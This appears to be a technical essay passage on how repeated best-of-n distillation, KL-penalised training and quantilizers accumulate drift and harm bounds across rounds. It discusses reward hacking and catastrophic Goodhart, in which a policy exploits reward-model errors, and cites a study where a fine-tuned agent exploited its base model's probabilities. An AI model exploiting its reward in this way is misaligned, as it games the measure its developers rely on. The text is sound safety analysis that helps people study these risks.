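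The same accumulation occurs in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where each round maximises the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from an anchor model. The exact solution is the anchor's distribution multiplied by exp(ηr) and renormalised, where r is the reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the anchor is always the latest model. After t exact rounds from a starting model π₀, the probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(tηr(y)). One round anchored to π₀ with a penalty 1/t as strong gives the same model. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds the same accumulation when each round trains on answers from the latest model, weighted by exp(ηr).

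The two-answer coin shows how weak a per-round penalty can be. With a reward of 1 for the better answer, 0 for the worse, and η = 0.1, no round moves the model more than 0.00125 nats, and the divergences over 100 rounds sum to about 0.025 nats. Yet after those rounds the odds of the better answer have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model is 0.693 nats from π₀, which is nearly the maximum possible for this coin.

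The tilt accumulates faster with best-of-n than with a KL penalty. One round of best-of-n applies a tilt of strength n − 1 to the log of an answer's quantile under the current model. Each round also multiplies that log quantile by n, so the next round's tilt is n times as strong in terms of the base model's quantiles. Over k rounds, the strengths n − 1, n(n − 1), n²(n − 1) and so on add up to n^k − 1. With a KL penalty, the reward stays the same from round to round, and the strengths add up to only tη.

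Huang and colleagues find this accumulation useful because they want training to reach the highest reward even when a strong penalty keeps each round small and easy to solve. Under exact updates, the average reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by at most (ln C)/(ηt), where C is the average number of draws the base model needs to produce a top-scoring answer. If C is 100 and η is 1, 47 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 of the maximum. With a penalty ten times as strong (η = 0.1), 461 rounds are enough. The stronger penalty only delays the result, which is a problem for a developer who chose the penalty to keep the model close to π₀. J-BOND has an optional penalty of this kind that pulls the model towards its moving anchor, and Sessa and colleagues found that increasing it slowed the drift from the original model.

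### Win rate and sampling cost

The win rate over the base model also follows from the identity. Putting n^k into the single-round win rate shows that, when answers do not repeat, the model after k rounds outscores π₀ with probability

n^k/(n^k + 1)

After k rounds, the odds that the model's answer beats one from π₀ are n^k to 1, so each round multiplies the odds by n. With best-of-2, every model beats its predecessor two times out of three, and the tenth beats π₀ 99.9% of the time. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, each best-of-2 round adds 120 points against any fixed earlier model. These figures count the answer with the higher proxy reward as the winner, so they do not show that people would prefer the answers.

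A measured win rate w over the base model also gives an effective n, the value of n at which a single round of best-of-n selection from π₀ would have the same win rate. This is w/(1−w), or about 32 for a win rate of 97%. The estimate becomes unreliable at large n. Best-of-512 loses to the base model about once in 513 comparisons and best-of-1,024 about once in 1,025, so a thousand comparisons are too few to distinguish them reliably.

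Repeated answers affect the win rate less than they affect KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win rate is at most n/(n+1) if a tie counts as half a win, and that the shortfall is at most (n−1)/2 times the probability that two base-model draws match. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the win rate after ten rounds of best-of-2 (n = 1,024) is within about 0.0005 of n/(n+1), whereas the corresponding bound for KL divergence allows an error of 2.1 nats.

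Small rounds save draws because each one starts from the previous round's improvement. Reaching best-of-N in rounds of size n takes about n·(ln N)/(ln n) draws. Among whole numbers, this is smallest at n = 3, but only slightly. Seven rounds of best-of-3 use 21 draws and reach best-of-2,187, while eleven rounds of best-of-2 use 22 and reach best-of-2,048. For the same N, rounds of best-of-4 use as many draws as rounds of best-of-2 but need only half as many distillations.

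The comparison of 20 draws with 1,024 leaves out training, which the developer has to do ten times instead of once. It also assumes that a round visits each prompt once and draws only the n candidates. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt to estimate quantiles in their summarisation experiments, and when they ran separate rounds, each one lasted 1,000 training steps. J-BOND uses only three samples per prompt at each step, two from the anchor and one from the student. Repeated rounds do save draws, but how many they save in practice depends on how many steps the student needs to learn each new distribution.

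### When answers repeat

The identity still holds when answers repeat, but the formula for total KL becomes an upper bound, as it is for a single round. Three rounds of best-of-2 on the coin match one round of best-of-8, which gives the worse answer with probability 1/256. The true divergence from π₀, with h again the binary entropy, is

KL(π₃ ‖ π₀) = ln 2 − h(1/256) ≈ 0.67 nats

The formula gives ln 8 − 7/8, or 1.20 nats, nearly twice as much.

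Adding up the true KL divergences of the three rounds, by contrast, underestimates the total. They are 0.131, 0.123 and 0.050 nats, which sum to 0.30, less than half the true total of 0.67. Averaging each round's log ratio over answers from π₃ instead gives 0.401, 0.217 and 0.050 nats, which add up to the true total.

Adding up the single-round formula's values can still underestimate the total divergence, even though the formula never understates the divergence of any one round. For the coin, three rounds give 3 × 0.193, or 0.58 nats, which is below the true 0.67. With a fixed ranking and exact distillation, applying the formula to n^k does give an upper bound on the total.

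## How the quantilizer cost bound multiplies

The cost bounds of successive rounds multiply. Over k rounds, the bound becomes (1/q)^k for a q-quantilizer and n^k for best-of-n, so ten rounds of best-of-2 can raise an expected cost by a factor of up to 1,024. The increase comes close to this limit when the harmful outputs rank at the very top under the proxy reward, and there is no increase when harm is unrelated to rank.

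### Proving the bound

Write Q(y) for the probability that the quantilizer returns answer y, and C(y) for that answer's cost. An answer wholly inside the top fraction q has Q(y) = π₀(y)/q, and an answer outside it has Q(y) = 0. If an answer straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability left over by the answers above it. That is at most π₀(y)/q, because this answer and those above it together have a base probability of at least q. Every answer therefore satisfies

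Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q

Multiplying both sides by C(y) and adding up over all answers gives Taylor's bound:

Σ Q(y)·C(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y)·C(y)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base model's. The proof requires that C is never negative. Suppose half the base model's answers do one unit of hidden harm and the other half do one unit of hidden good. The base model's expected cost is then zero, so the bound, which is a multiple of it, is also zero. But if the proxy reward ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer does one unit of harm every time.

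Carey extended the bound to cases like this. If the base model's average net harm is at most k, and no answer does more hidden good than c, the quantilizer's average net harm is at most

k/q + (1/q − 1)·c

The proof applies Taylor's bound to the amount by which each answer falls short of c, which is never negative. In the example, k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.5, so the formula gives one unit of harm, which equals the actual harm. The second term matters when 1/q is large. At 1/q = 1,024, the possible loss of hidden benefits worth only 0.01 each adds 10.2 units to the bound.

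LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, a developer can approximate one by drawing m candidates from π₀ and picking one at random from the best j. Each candidate is picked with probability at most 1/j. Summing over the m candidates shows that the procedure returns answer y with probability at most (m/j)·π₀(y), so the cost bound is m/j.

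Best-of-n is the case where m = n and j = 1, which gives a bound of n. Picking at random among the best 10 of 100 candidates has the same bound as best-of-10, but its answers rank higher on average by the proxy reward. Their average quantile is 0.946, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for an exact 0.1-quantilizer.

### Why quantilizers are optimal

Suppose the new model's expected cost must be at most M times that of the base model π₀ for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns 1 to a particular answer and 0 to all others, so its expected value is that answer's probability. The new model therefore cannot give any answer more than M times as often as π₀ does. The proof above shows that this cap is also sufficient, so bounding every expected cost in this way is equivalent to limiting the maximum ratio to M.

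To get the highest expected proxy reward that the cap allows, the developer gives the top-ranked answer the maximum probability, M·π₀(y), then does the same for each next answer until the probabilities add up to 1. At that point, the chosen answers make up the top 1/M of the base distribution, so the result is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

Best-of-n raises the probability of only the very top answers by the full factor of n, so it doesn't use everything its cost bound allows. A commenter in *explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, calls it simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. For the same win rate, its cost bound is about twice as large. A 0.1-quantilizer beats the base model 95% of the time with a bound of 10, while best-of-n needs n = 19, and so a bound of 19, to match it.

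The same commenter points out that Taylor's theorem applies when the developer knows only that the cost is low on average under the base model. A developer who knows more about the cost can do better. For example, if invented death tolls are the only concern in the flood summaries, filtering out summaries that contain them would protect readers better than limiting how hard the system selects.

### Several rounds

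The maximum ratio after k rounds is at most the product of the separate maxima, so the cost bounds multiply as well.

For quantilizers with a fixed ranking, the product is also the exact maximum ratio of the final model, provided the base model can still supply answers that far up the ranking. Let G₀(y) be the probability that an answer from π₀ ranks at least as high as y. Quantilizing divides this probability by q, up to a maximum of 1, so after k rounds

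G_k(y) = min[1, G₀(y)/q^k]

Running k rounds of quantilizing at q gives the same result as a single quantilizer at q^k, so the k rounds are also optimal for their bound. For example, the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, and the bound is 100. Similarly, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k, which gives a bound of n^k.

The two methods differ in how KL divergence accumulates:

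| Ten rounds of | KL of each round (nats) | Sum over rounds (nats) | KL from π₀ (nats) | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.693 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.193 | 1.93 | 5.93 | 1,024 |

A quantilizer's KL divergence adds exactly because every answer it can return has the same log ratio, ln(1/q), so the average stays the same even when later rounds change which answers the model gives. The developer can recover the cost bound by exponentiating the sum, since e^6.93 is 1,024. For best-of-2, the same calculation gives e^1.93, or about 7, which is far too low a bound.

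The per-round KL divergences add up exactly to the final model's divergence from π₀ only if no answer straddles a cut-off. On the two-answer coin, two rounds with q = 0.6 move the model 0.243 and then 0.182 nats, for a total of 0.425. But the final model always gives the better answer, so it is 0.693 nats from π₀. The cost bound still holds in this case.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) describes how repeatedly alternating quantilizing with distillation weakens the bound until, in the limit, there is none. If the trusted distribution produces a catastrophe with probability below c, the risk is at most c/q after one round and c/q^k after k rounds. The bound becomes useless when c/q^k reaches 1, which for a one-in-a-million catastrophe takes six rounds with q = 0.1 or twenty with q = 0.5.

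In Demski's scheme, each round also produces the value function and the trusted distribution for the next. Demski suggested that later rounds might therefore get better at recognising catastrophes, so that each round would add less risk than the last and the total would stay small, but could not show that the improvement would be large enough. This argument doesn't apply to a fixed proxy reward, which scores the same answers wrongly in every round.

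### How close a harm can come to the bound

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer above everything else. Best-of-1,024 returns it whenever at least one of the 1,024 draws produces it, which has probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,024 ≈ 0.00102

The harm rate is now about 0.1%, which is 1,023.5 times the original rate and just under the bound of 1,024. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 reaches the bound exactly.

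Most harms will grow more slowly because the reward model doesn't rank them so high. This table shows four harms that all start at one answer per million, with figures in harmful answers per million after repeated rounds of best-of-2:

| Rounds | Cost bound | Harm at the very top | Harm spread evenly over the top 1% | Harm at quantile 0.99 only | Harm unrelated to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
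| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 72 | 36 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 100 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32,237 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | none | 649,564 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The last column follows from the density of the selected answer's quantile. If harmful answers are equally common at every rank, choosing by rank does not change how often they appear. With N = n^k, the general formula is

expected cost after k rounds = ∫₀¹ c(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

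where c(u) is the average cost of the base model's answers at quantile u. If c(u) is the same everywhere, the integral equals the base model's cost for any N.

If harm is spread evenly over the top 1% of the original model's answers, its rate levels off at 100 times the original after enough rounds. By then nearly all the model's answers come from that 1%, so selecting further within it doesn't change the rate of harm.

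The harm at quantile 0.99 grows to 36 times its original rate by the seventh round, then almost disappears by the tenth as higher-scoring answers displace it. The harm at the very top of the score distribution stays rare for ten rounds but makes up about two thirds of answers by the twentieth.

The bound holds in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on where harmful answers fall in the ranking. A developer who can estimate c(u) from a sample of base-model answers could forecast the harm instead of bounding it. But for N = 1,024, the forecast depends almost entirely on the top few thousandths of the ranking, where an ordinary sample contains very few answers.

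### Why KL divergence cannot replace the maximum ratio

Suppose a developer knows only that a model is 5.93 nats from π₀, as it is after ten rounds of best-of-2, and wants to limit the one-in-a-million harm. Dividing all answers into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so if the new harm rate is s,

s·ln(s/10⁻⁶) + (1−s)·ln[(1−s)/(1−10⁻⁶)] ≤ 5.93

The largest s that satisfies this is about 0.48. A model that gives the harmful answer 48% of the time, and scales down the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor, has the same KL divergence from π₀ as best-of-1,024. Its maximum ratio is about 480,000.

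| Selection from π₀ | KL from π₀ (nats) | Highest harm rate the KL figure permits | Highest harm rate the maximum ratio permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.193 | 2.1% | 0.0002% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.835 | 17% | 0.0016% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.175 | 27% | 0.0064% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 5.932 | 48% | 0.10% |

Even a KL limit as small as the divergence from a single best-of-2 round would allow the harm to become more than 20,000 times as common. If the harm's rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to s, it contributes about s·ln(s/10⁻⁶) to the KL divergence, so making the harm a million times rarer initially only roughly doubles the logarithm. A bound on the maximum ratio instead limits the new rate to a fixed multiple of the starting rate.

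To guarantee through KL divergence alone that the harm stays near 0.1%, the developer would have to keep the model within 0.006 nats of π₀. Best-of-n reaches that limit at n ≈ 1.12, where it beats the base model only 53% of the time. Conversely, a maximum ratio of M guarantees a KL divergence of at most ln M, because KL divergence is the average of the log ratio and an average cannot exceed the largest value.

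Extreme reward scores raise the same issue. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies scores whose chance of exceeding t falls off roughly as exp(−t^θ). When θ is below 1, very high scores are not rare enough for a KL limit to bound the average score. With θ = 0.5, for instance, answers with total base probability p can have scores of about [ln(1/p)]². Raising their total probability to ε/ln(1/p) adds roughly ε nats of KL divergence but raises the average score by about ε·ln(1/p), an amount that grows without limit as p shrinks.

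If those scores are errors by the reward model, the policy appears to improve without limit while its answers get no better, a failure known as catastrophic Goodhart. For best-of-n, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that the average score grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure because it cannot make any answer more than n times as likely, however high its score.

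KL divergence is still a better safeguard than some alternatives, such as total variation distance. Best-of-1,024 has a total variation distance of 0.992 from π₀, and a limit at that value alone would allow the probability of a harm to rise from zero to 99.2%. A finite KL limit at least keeps the probability of any answer that π₀ never gives at zero, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

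### Many decisions instead of many rounds

When a system makes many decisions in sequence, the bound depends on whether their costs add up separately or arise from their combination.

Suppose a system makes twenty decisions, each between two options that the base model picks with equal probability. A 0.5-quantilizer always takes the option with the higher proxy reward. If each decision has its own cost, the expected total cost is at most twice the base model's, the same factor as for one decision. But suppose the only harm comes from one particular sequence of twenty choices, which the base model produces about once in a million runs. If that sequence consists of the twenty higher-reward options, the quantilizer produces it every time, although no single option became more than twice as likely.

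The bound on a cost that depends on the combination of m independent decisions is therefore (1/q)^m. This is one reason MIRI warns about repeated games. A developer can avoid the exponent by ranking whole sequences and quantilizing once, but this gives up some reward.

For example, a system might pick two numbers between 0 and 1 and score their sum, with a base distribution that picks both uniformly. Quantilizing each number separately with q = 1/8 restricts both to the range from 0.875 to 1. The average score is 1.875, but the expected cost can grow 64-fold if only pairs in that range are costly. Quantilizing the pair as a whole with q = 1/8 allows any two numbers that sum to at least 1.5. This lowers the average score to 1.667, but the expected cost can grow at most eightfold.

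This choice also arises within a single answer from a language model. Beirami and colleagues extended their KL bounds to blockwise best-of-n, which selects an answer one section at a time instead of as a whole. Selecting the best of four versions of each section, ten sections in a row, can raise the probability of a particular complete answer by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, compared with at most four when selecting among four complete answers.

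The bound multiplies across both training rounds and decisions. After ten rounds of best-of-2 on separate decisions, each decision has a bound of 1,024. A harm that requires three such decisions together has a bound of 1,024³, or about a billion. The two kinds of repetition need different tests. Extra training rounds can make a single answer more dangerous, which a developer can detect by checking answers one at a time, but that check may miss harm that comes from a combination of decisions.

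### The objection that a quantilizer is only a limited optimizer

Some critics argue that a q-quantilizer is just an optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Their argument has two halves, both of which hold only up to a constant number of bits. The first is that such an optimizer can do as well as the quantilizer. In a long numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution, one in the top fraction q usually appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so the optimizer can specify its position with about log₂(1/q) bits.

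For the second half, suppose the base distribution gives extra weight to strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy that b bits can describe has a base probability of roughly 2^(−b), so a quantilizer with q slightly below that probability must do at least as well as that strategy. The critics conclude that if limiting an optimizer's output is not a satisfactory safety measure, quantilization isn't one either.

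The base-2 logarithm of the maximum ratio measures the strength of selection in bits. A 0.1-quantilizer applies 3.3 bits and best-of-1,024 applies 10. Because the maximum ratios multiply over rounds, the bits add, and each round of best-of-2 adds one. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to near certainty takes about 20 bits, so after twenty rounds the cost bound no longer limits how often such an answer is chosen.

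However, the equivalence covers only the proxy reward the two systems can achieve, not their cost. The optimizer in the first half of the argument always returns the same strategy from a fixed list. If the base distribution gives that strategy one time in a billion, the maximum ratio is a billion, however few bits the optimizer used. Carey makes the related point that, when actions are continuous, any system that settles on a single action can incur unlimited hidden loss. This includes systems that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on choosing at random among many acceptable answers.

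The second half of the argument also relies on a base distribution that favours short descriptions. Ten bits of selection among the answers of a well-tested model are much safer than ten bits among arbitrary programs, some of which might be both short and dangerous. The critics are right that q alone does not make a system safe. Most of the safety has to come from the base distribution, so a count of bits means little until the developer specifies that distribution.

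### Whether the base model deserves trust

The bound is a multiple of the base model's expected cost, so it is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of that cost. Carey sets a modest condition for a usable base, which is that the demonstrations have an average hidden loss of at most k. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the explicit goal but should then show it in the demonstrations.

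Repeated rounds make the condition much harder to verify. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 answers from the base model and finds no harm. With 95% confidence, the true harm rate is below about 0.03%. After ten rounds of best-of-2, the bound is 1,024 times as large, or 31%. To show with the same confidence that the rate after ten rounds is below 1%, the developer would need to check about 300,000 base model answers and find no harm. Each further round doubles this number.

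The guarantee can also fail in the first round. Demski pointed out that for a difficult task, outputs that fit the training data and have the right goals may be rarer than catastrophic ones. In that case c is larger than the q needed to find a good output, so c/q exceeds 1. The base distribution then has to be much safer than random search, and building such a distribution is most of the work.

For language models, the base model is usually an imitation of people the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, showed that a model can be close to such an imitation without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is well trained. But a new model identical to the imitator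 is zero nats from it and infinitely far from the people. The maximum ratio has the same weakness, since the ratio of imitator to people is infinite for that action. The cost bound relative to π₀ is still correct, but the developer cannot use the people's harm rate as the starting point for that bound.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. They analysed an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator has no evidence against the hypothesis that people will now pursue the reward by any means. If that change in behaviour takes Δ extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−Δ). A reinforcement learning agent can then adopt the behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ·ln 2 nats,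 or 13.9 nats for 20 bits. A quantilizer cost bound of 2²⁰, which twenty rounds of best-of-2 would produce, doesn't rule out the 20-bit case either.

More data about the people helps surprisingly little. As the data grows, the simplest remaining unprecedented event becomes more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They therefore suggest a different kind of imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading its probability over possible actions. Their version requires too much computation to run exactly, and they had no way to test it.

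The theorem applies to an idealised imitator over a whole lifetime of actions, so it does not give a harm rate for any real model. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent with a KL penalty towards the language model Mixtral-8x7B, and found that it exploited the non-negligible probability the base model gives to simple behaviours. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. In practice, a developer who distils repeatedly would need to measure the harm rate of π₀ itself, including on unusual prompts, before multiplying it by n^k.

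## When the reward changes or the choice is noisy

Repeating best-of-n for k rounds matches a single best-of-n^k selection only if every round ranks the answers the same way. In practice, developers retrain reward models between rounds, and human judges are inconsistent. The total KL divergence can then be larger or smaller than the sum over rounds. But for any sequence of rewards, no answer becomes more than n^k times as likely as under the base model, and the total KL divergence never exceeds the single-round formula's value for best-of-n^k. Neither limit holds in general for training with a KL penalty.

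### Same, independent and reversed rankings

When a model almost never repeats an answer, each exact round of best-of-2 produces a model 0.193 nats from its predecessor, whatever the ranking. Over two rounds, these distances always sum to 0.386 nats, but the final model's distance from π₀ depends on how the two rankings are related.

Suppose the first round of best-of-2 ranks answers by accuracy and the second by style, and that the two are independent in the base model's answers. Selecting for accuracy then leaves the distribution of style unchanged, so an answer at quantile u for accuracy and v for style becomes 2u·2v times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is log 2u + log 2v, and its average over the final distribution is the KL divergence from the base model, which therefore equals the sum of the two rounds' divergences.

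If the second ranking reverses the first, the second round keeps the worse of two answers from π₁. An answer from π₁ lies above quantile u with probability 1 − u², and the worse of two does so with probability (1 − u²)². The resulting density is

p(u) = 4u(1 − u²)

and the KL divergence from π₀ is ln 4 − 5/4, or 0.136 nats. The second round does not undo the first. It removes most of the best answers after the first round has removed most of the worst, which leaves the model with mediocre ones.

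| Second ranking | First round's log ratio, averaged over π₂ | Second round's log ratio, averaged over π₂ | KL from π₀ (nats) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.443 | 0.193 | 0.636 | 4 |
| Independent | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.386 | 4 |
| Reversed | −0.057 | 0.193 | 0.136 | 1.54 |

The total stays between 0.136 and 0.636 for any second ranking. Only the average of the first round's log ratio varies. That average is highest when the second ranking matches the first and lowest when it reverses the first.

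Over a longer sequence, even opposed rewards can make the drift exceed the sum. If a developer keeps alternating between a ranking and its reverse, each pair of rounds turns a cumulative probability F into 1 − (1 − F²)². This leaves F = 0.618 unchanged, raises values above it and lowers values below it, so the model's answers gather around quantile 0.618 of the base model. The first pair of rounds adds 0.136 nats and the second adds 0.302. Later pairs add close to 0.424 nats each, which is more than the 0.386 nats each pair contributes to the sum.

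### Limits for any sequence of rewards

One round's maximum ratio is at most n because the selected answer is always one of the n draws. This is true for any selection rule, so the cost bound of n^k over k rounds still holds when the reward model changes or the judge is noisy or even malicious.

A simple limit on the KL divergence follows. The log ratio of each of the first k − 1 rounds is at most ln n, and the last round contributes at most the single-round formula, so the total is at most

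k ln n − 1 + 1/n

A closer argument replaces 1/n with n^(−k). With exact distillation, a sample from π_k is distributed like the winner of a knockout tournament between N = n^k draws from π₀, even if a different judge decides each stage. Let B be the model that takes N draws from π₀ and returns the one with the highest ratio π_k/π₀. Writing E for an average over the model in the subscript,

KL(π_k ‖ π₀) = E_π_k[ln(π_k/π₀)] ≤ E_B[ln(π_k/π₀)] ≤ E_B[ln(B/π₀)] ≤ ln N − 1 + 1/N

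The first inequality holds because the tournament winner's ratio cannot exceed the highest ratio among the entrants. The second holds because the difference between its two sides is KL(B ‖ π_k), which is never negative. The third is the single-round formula. A model that never repeats an answer reaches this limit when every round uses the same ranking, so repeating one ranking is the worst case.

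Over ten rounds of best-of-2, the total KL divergence is at most 5.93 nats, whatever rewards are used. If the ten rankings are independent, the total is 1.93 nats. Even then, the maximum probability ratio can approach 1,024, for an answer near the top of all ten rankings.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers retrain reward models because a model being optimised starts to give answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four cycles of retraining and optimisation on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each cycle, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. The preferences came from a much larger reward model instead of human judges.

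Over-optimisation tended to fall with each cycle, as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences. Most methods gained little after three cycles, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The best results came from training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far. Wolf and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the limits for best-of-n do not apply to their models. In a best-of-n version, reward models that shared most of their training data would probably rank many answers alike, which would make the total drift larger than the sum of the drifts in each round.

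Retraining the reward model repairs earlier damage only if the new one penalises the flaw that the old one rewarded. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the first reward model ranks that answer highest through five rounds of best-of-2. The rate rises to about 32 in a million. If the new reward model ranks harmful answers no differently from others, the rate stays there. If it ranks them last, one more round cuts the rate to about one in a billion, because a harmful answer is now selected only when both draws are harmful.

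### Judges with fresh noise

A noisy judge weakens each round, but the rounds still accumulate. Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one three times out of four, with fresh errors in every comparison. An answer at quantile u becomes 0.5 + u times as likely, instead of 2u times with a perfect judge. Each round's KL divergence from the model before it is only 0.043 nats. After two rounds, the divergence from π₀ is 0.165 nats, nearly twice the 0.086 nats from adding the two rounds' divergences.

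Errors in individual choices average out over many choices, and each round pushes the model in the same direction. A reward model's mistakes don't average out within a round, because it repeats them in every comparison. If such mistakes dominated the rankings and were independent from one round to the next, the total drift would equal the sum of the drifts from each round.

The noisy judge also lowers the largest factor by which an answer's probability can grow, from 2 to 1.5 per round, or from 1,024 to about 58 over ten rounds. But the lower figures hold only if the judge is equally unreliable about every pair. A judge who always prefers one particular harmful answer can still double its probability in each round while it is rare, so 2^k remains the safe bound for k rounds.

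### Probabilistic choice among several answers

For many generative models, the selection comes from users. The image generator Midjourney shows four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects these picks, and later models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this loop. A user who sees n candidates chooses by the soft best-of-n rule with β = 1, so a candidate with reward r has weight exp(r). After exact retraining, the probability of an answer y has changed by the factor

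H(y) = E{ n·exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + Σ exp(r(yᵢ))] }

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 candidates and E averages over them. The fraction without the n is always below 1, so H(y) is always below n.

If the rewards span a range of at most R, each rival contributes at least exp(r(y) − R) to the sum, which gives a tighter limit:

H(y) ≤ n / [1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R)]

With four candidates and a range of 1, no answer can become more than 1.90 times as likely in one round. The cost bound after ten rounds is then about 620, compared with about a million for plain best-of-4.

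As n grows, each round approaches the tilted distribution of soft best-of-n. The tilts accumulate, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(k·r(y))

This is also exactly what training would produce if it maximised reward minus 1/k times the KL divergence from π₀. Users picking their favourites therefore has the same effect as optimising reward with a KL penalty that weakens every round. Ferbach and colleagues point out that nobody in this loop needs to know the reward function.

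The limiting distribution can be a good approximation for small n. When the rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that it is at most 0.27/n nats from the actual distribution after a single round. For the two-answer coin with rewards of 1 and 0, the first round multiplies the better answer's probability by 1.23 with two candidates and 1.36 with four, compared with 1.46 in the limit.

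If the rewards of two answers differ by only 0.01, the odds between them change by at most 1% in a round. Retraining that only swaps the order of two nearly tied answers therefore has little immediate effect, but in the large-n limit, the same gap changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 rounds. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can produce a completely different limiting model.

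### KL penalties with a moving reference

With a fixed reward, rounds of training with a KL penalty against the latest model accumulate in the same way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, linked this accumulation in image generators to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. They expect that using a moving average of the model as the reference would slow the accumulation but not stop it.

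The exponents also add when the reward changes. With a penalty of 1/η and a reward r_j in round j,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp{η[r₁(y) + … + r_k(y)]}

The order of the rounds makes no difference, and training on a reward and then on its negative restores π₀ exactly. Best-of-2 cannot restore π₀ this way, as we saw with the reversed rankings. Training against k reward models in turn is equivalent to one round on their average reward with a penalty 1/k as strong. Independent errors in the reward models therefore partly cancel, while an error they all share accumulates in full.

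The KL divergence has a simple form if the rewards are jointly Gaussian under the base model. Suppose each has standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ. Multiplying a Gaussian distribution by an exponential factor shifts its mean but leaves its spread unchanged, so every round moves the model η²σ²/2 nats. The total is half the variance of the summed exponent:

KL(π_k ‖ π₀) = (η²σ²/2)·k·[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

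The total is thus 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the sum over rounds. With the same reward throughout, ρ is 1 and the total grows as k². The following figures assume that each round moves the model 0.02 nats:

| Rounds | Sum over rounds (nats) | Total, independent rewards | Total, correlation 0.5 | Total, same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 101 | 200 |

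Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the total after 100 rounds almost eleven times the sum of the individual rounds' KL divergences. A developer who retrains the reward model every round can therefore still badly underestimate the drift by adding them up.

A Gaussian reward has no upper limit, and neither does exp(ηr), so the maximum ratio is infinite from the first round and no quantilizer cost bound exists. If the rewards span a range of at most R, the maximum ratio is at most exp(kηR). A real language model has finitely many possible answers, so growth in proportion to k² must eventually stop.

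### Curators who disagree

When people want different things, the outcome depends on whether their preferences take turns between rounds or mix within each round. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied mixing within a round. Each choice follows reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise, so the round multiplies an answer's probability by

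q·H₁(y) + (1 − q)·H₂(y)

where H₁ and H₂ are the factors for the two rewards. An example with three equally likely answers, q = 0.5 and a large number of candidates shows the difference:

| | r₁ | r₂ | Final share if rewards alternate by round | Final share if each choice draws a reward at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Answer B | 0 | 3 | 0% | 50% |
| Answer C | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
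| KL from π₀ (nats) | | | 1.10 | 0.41 |

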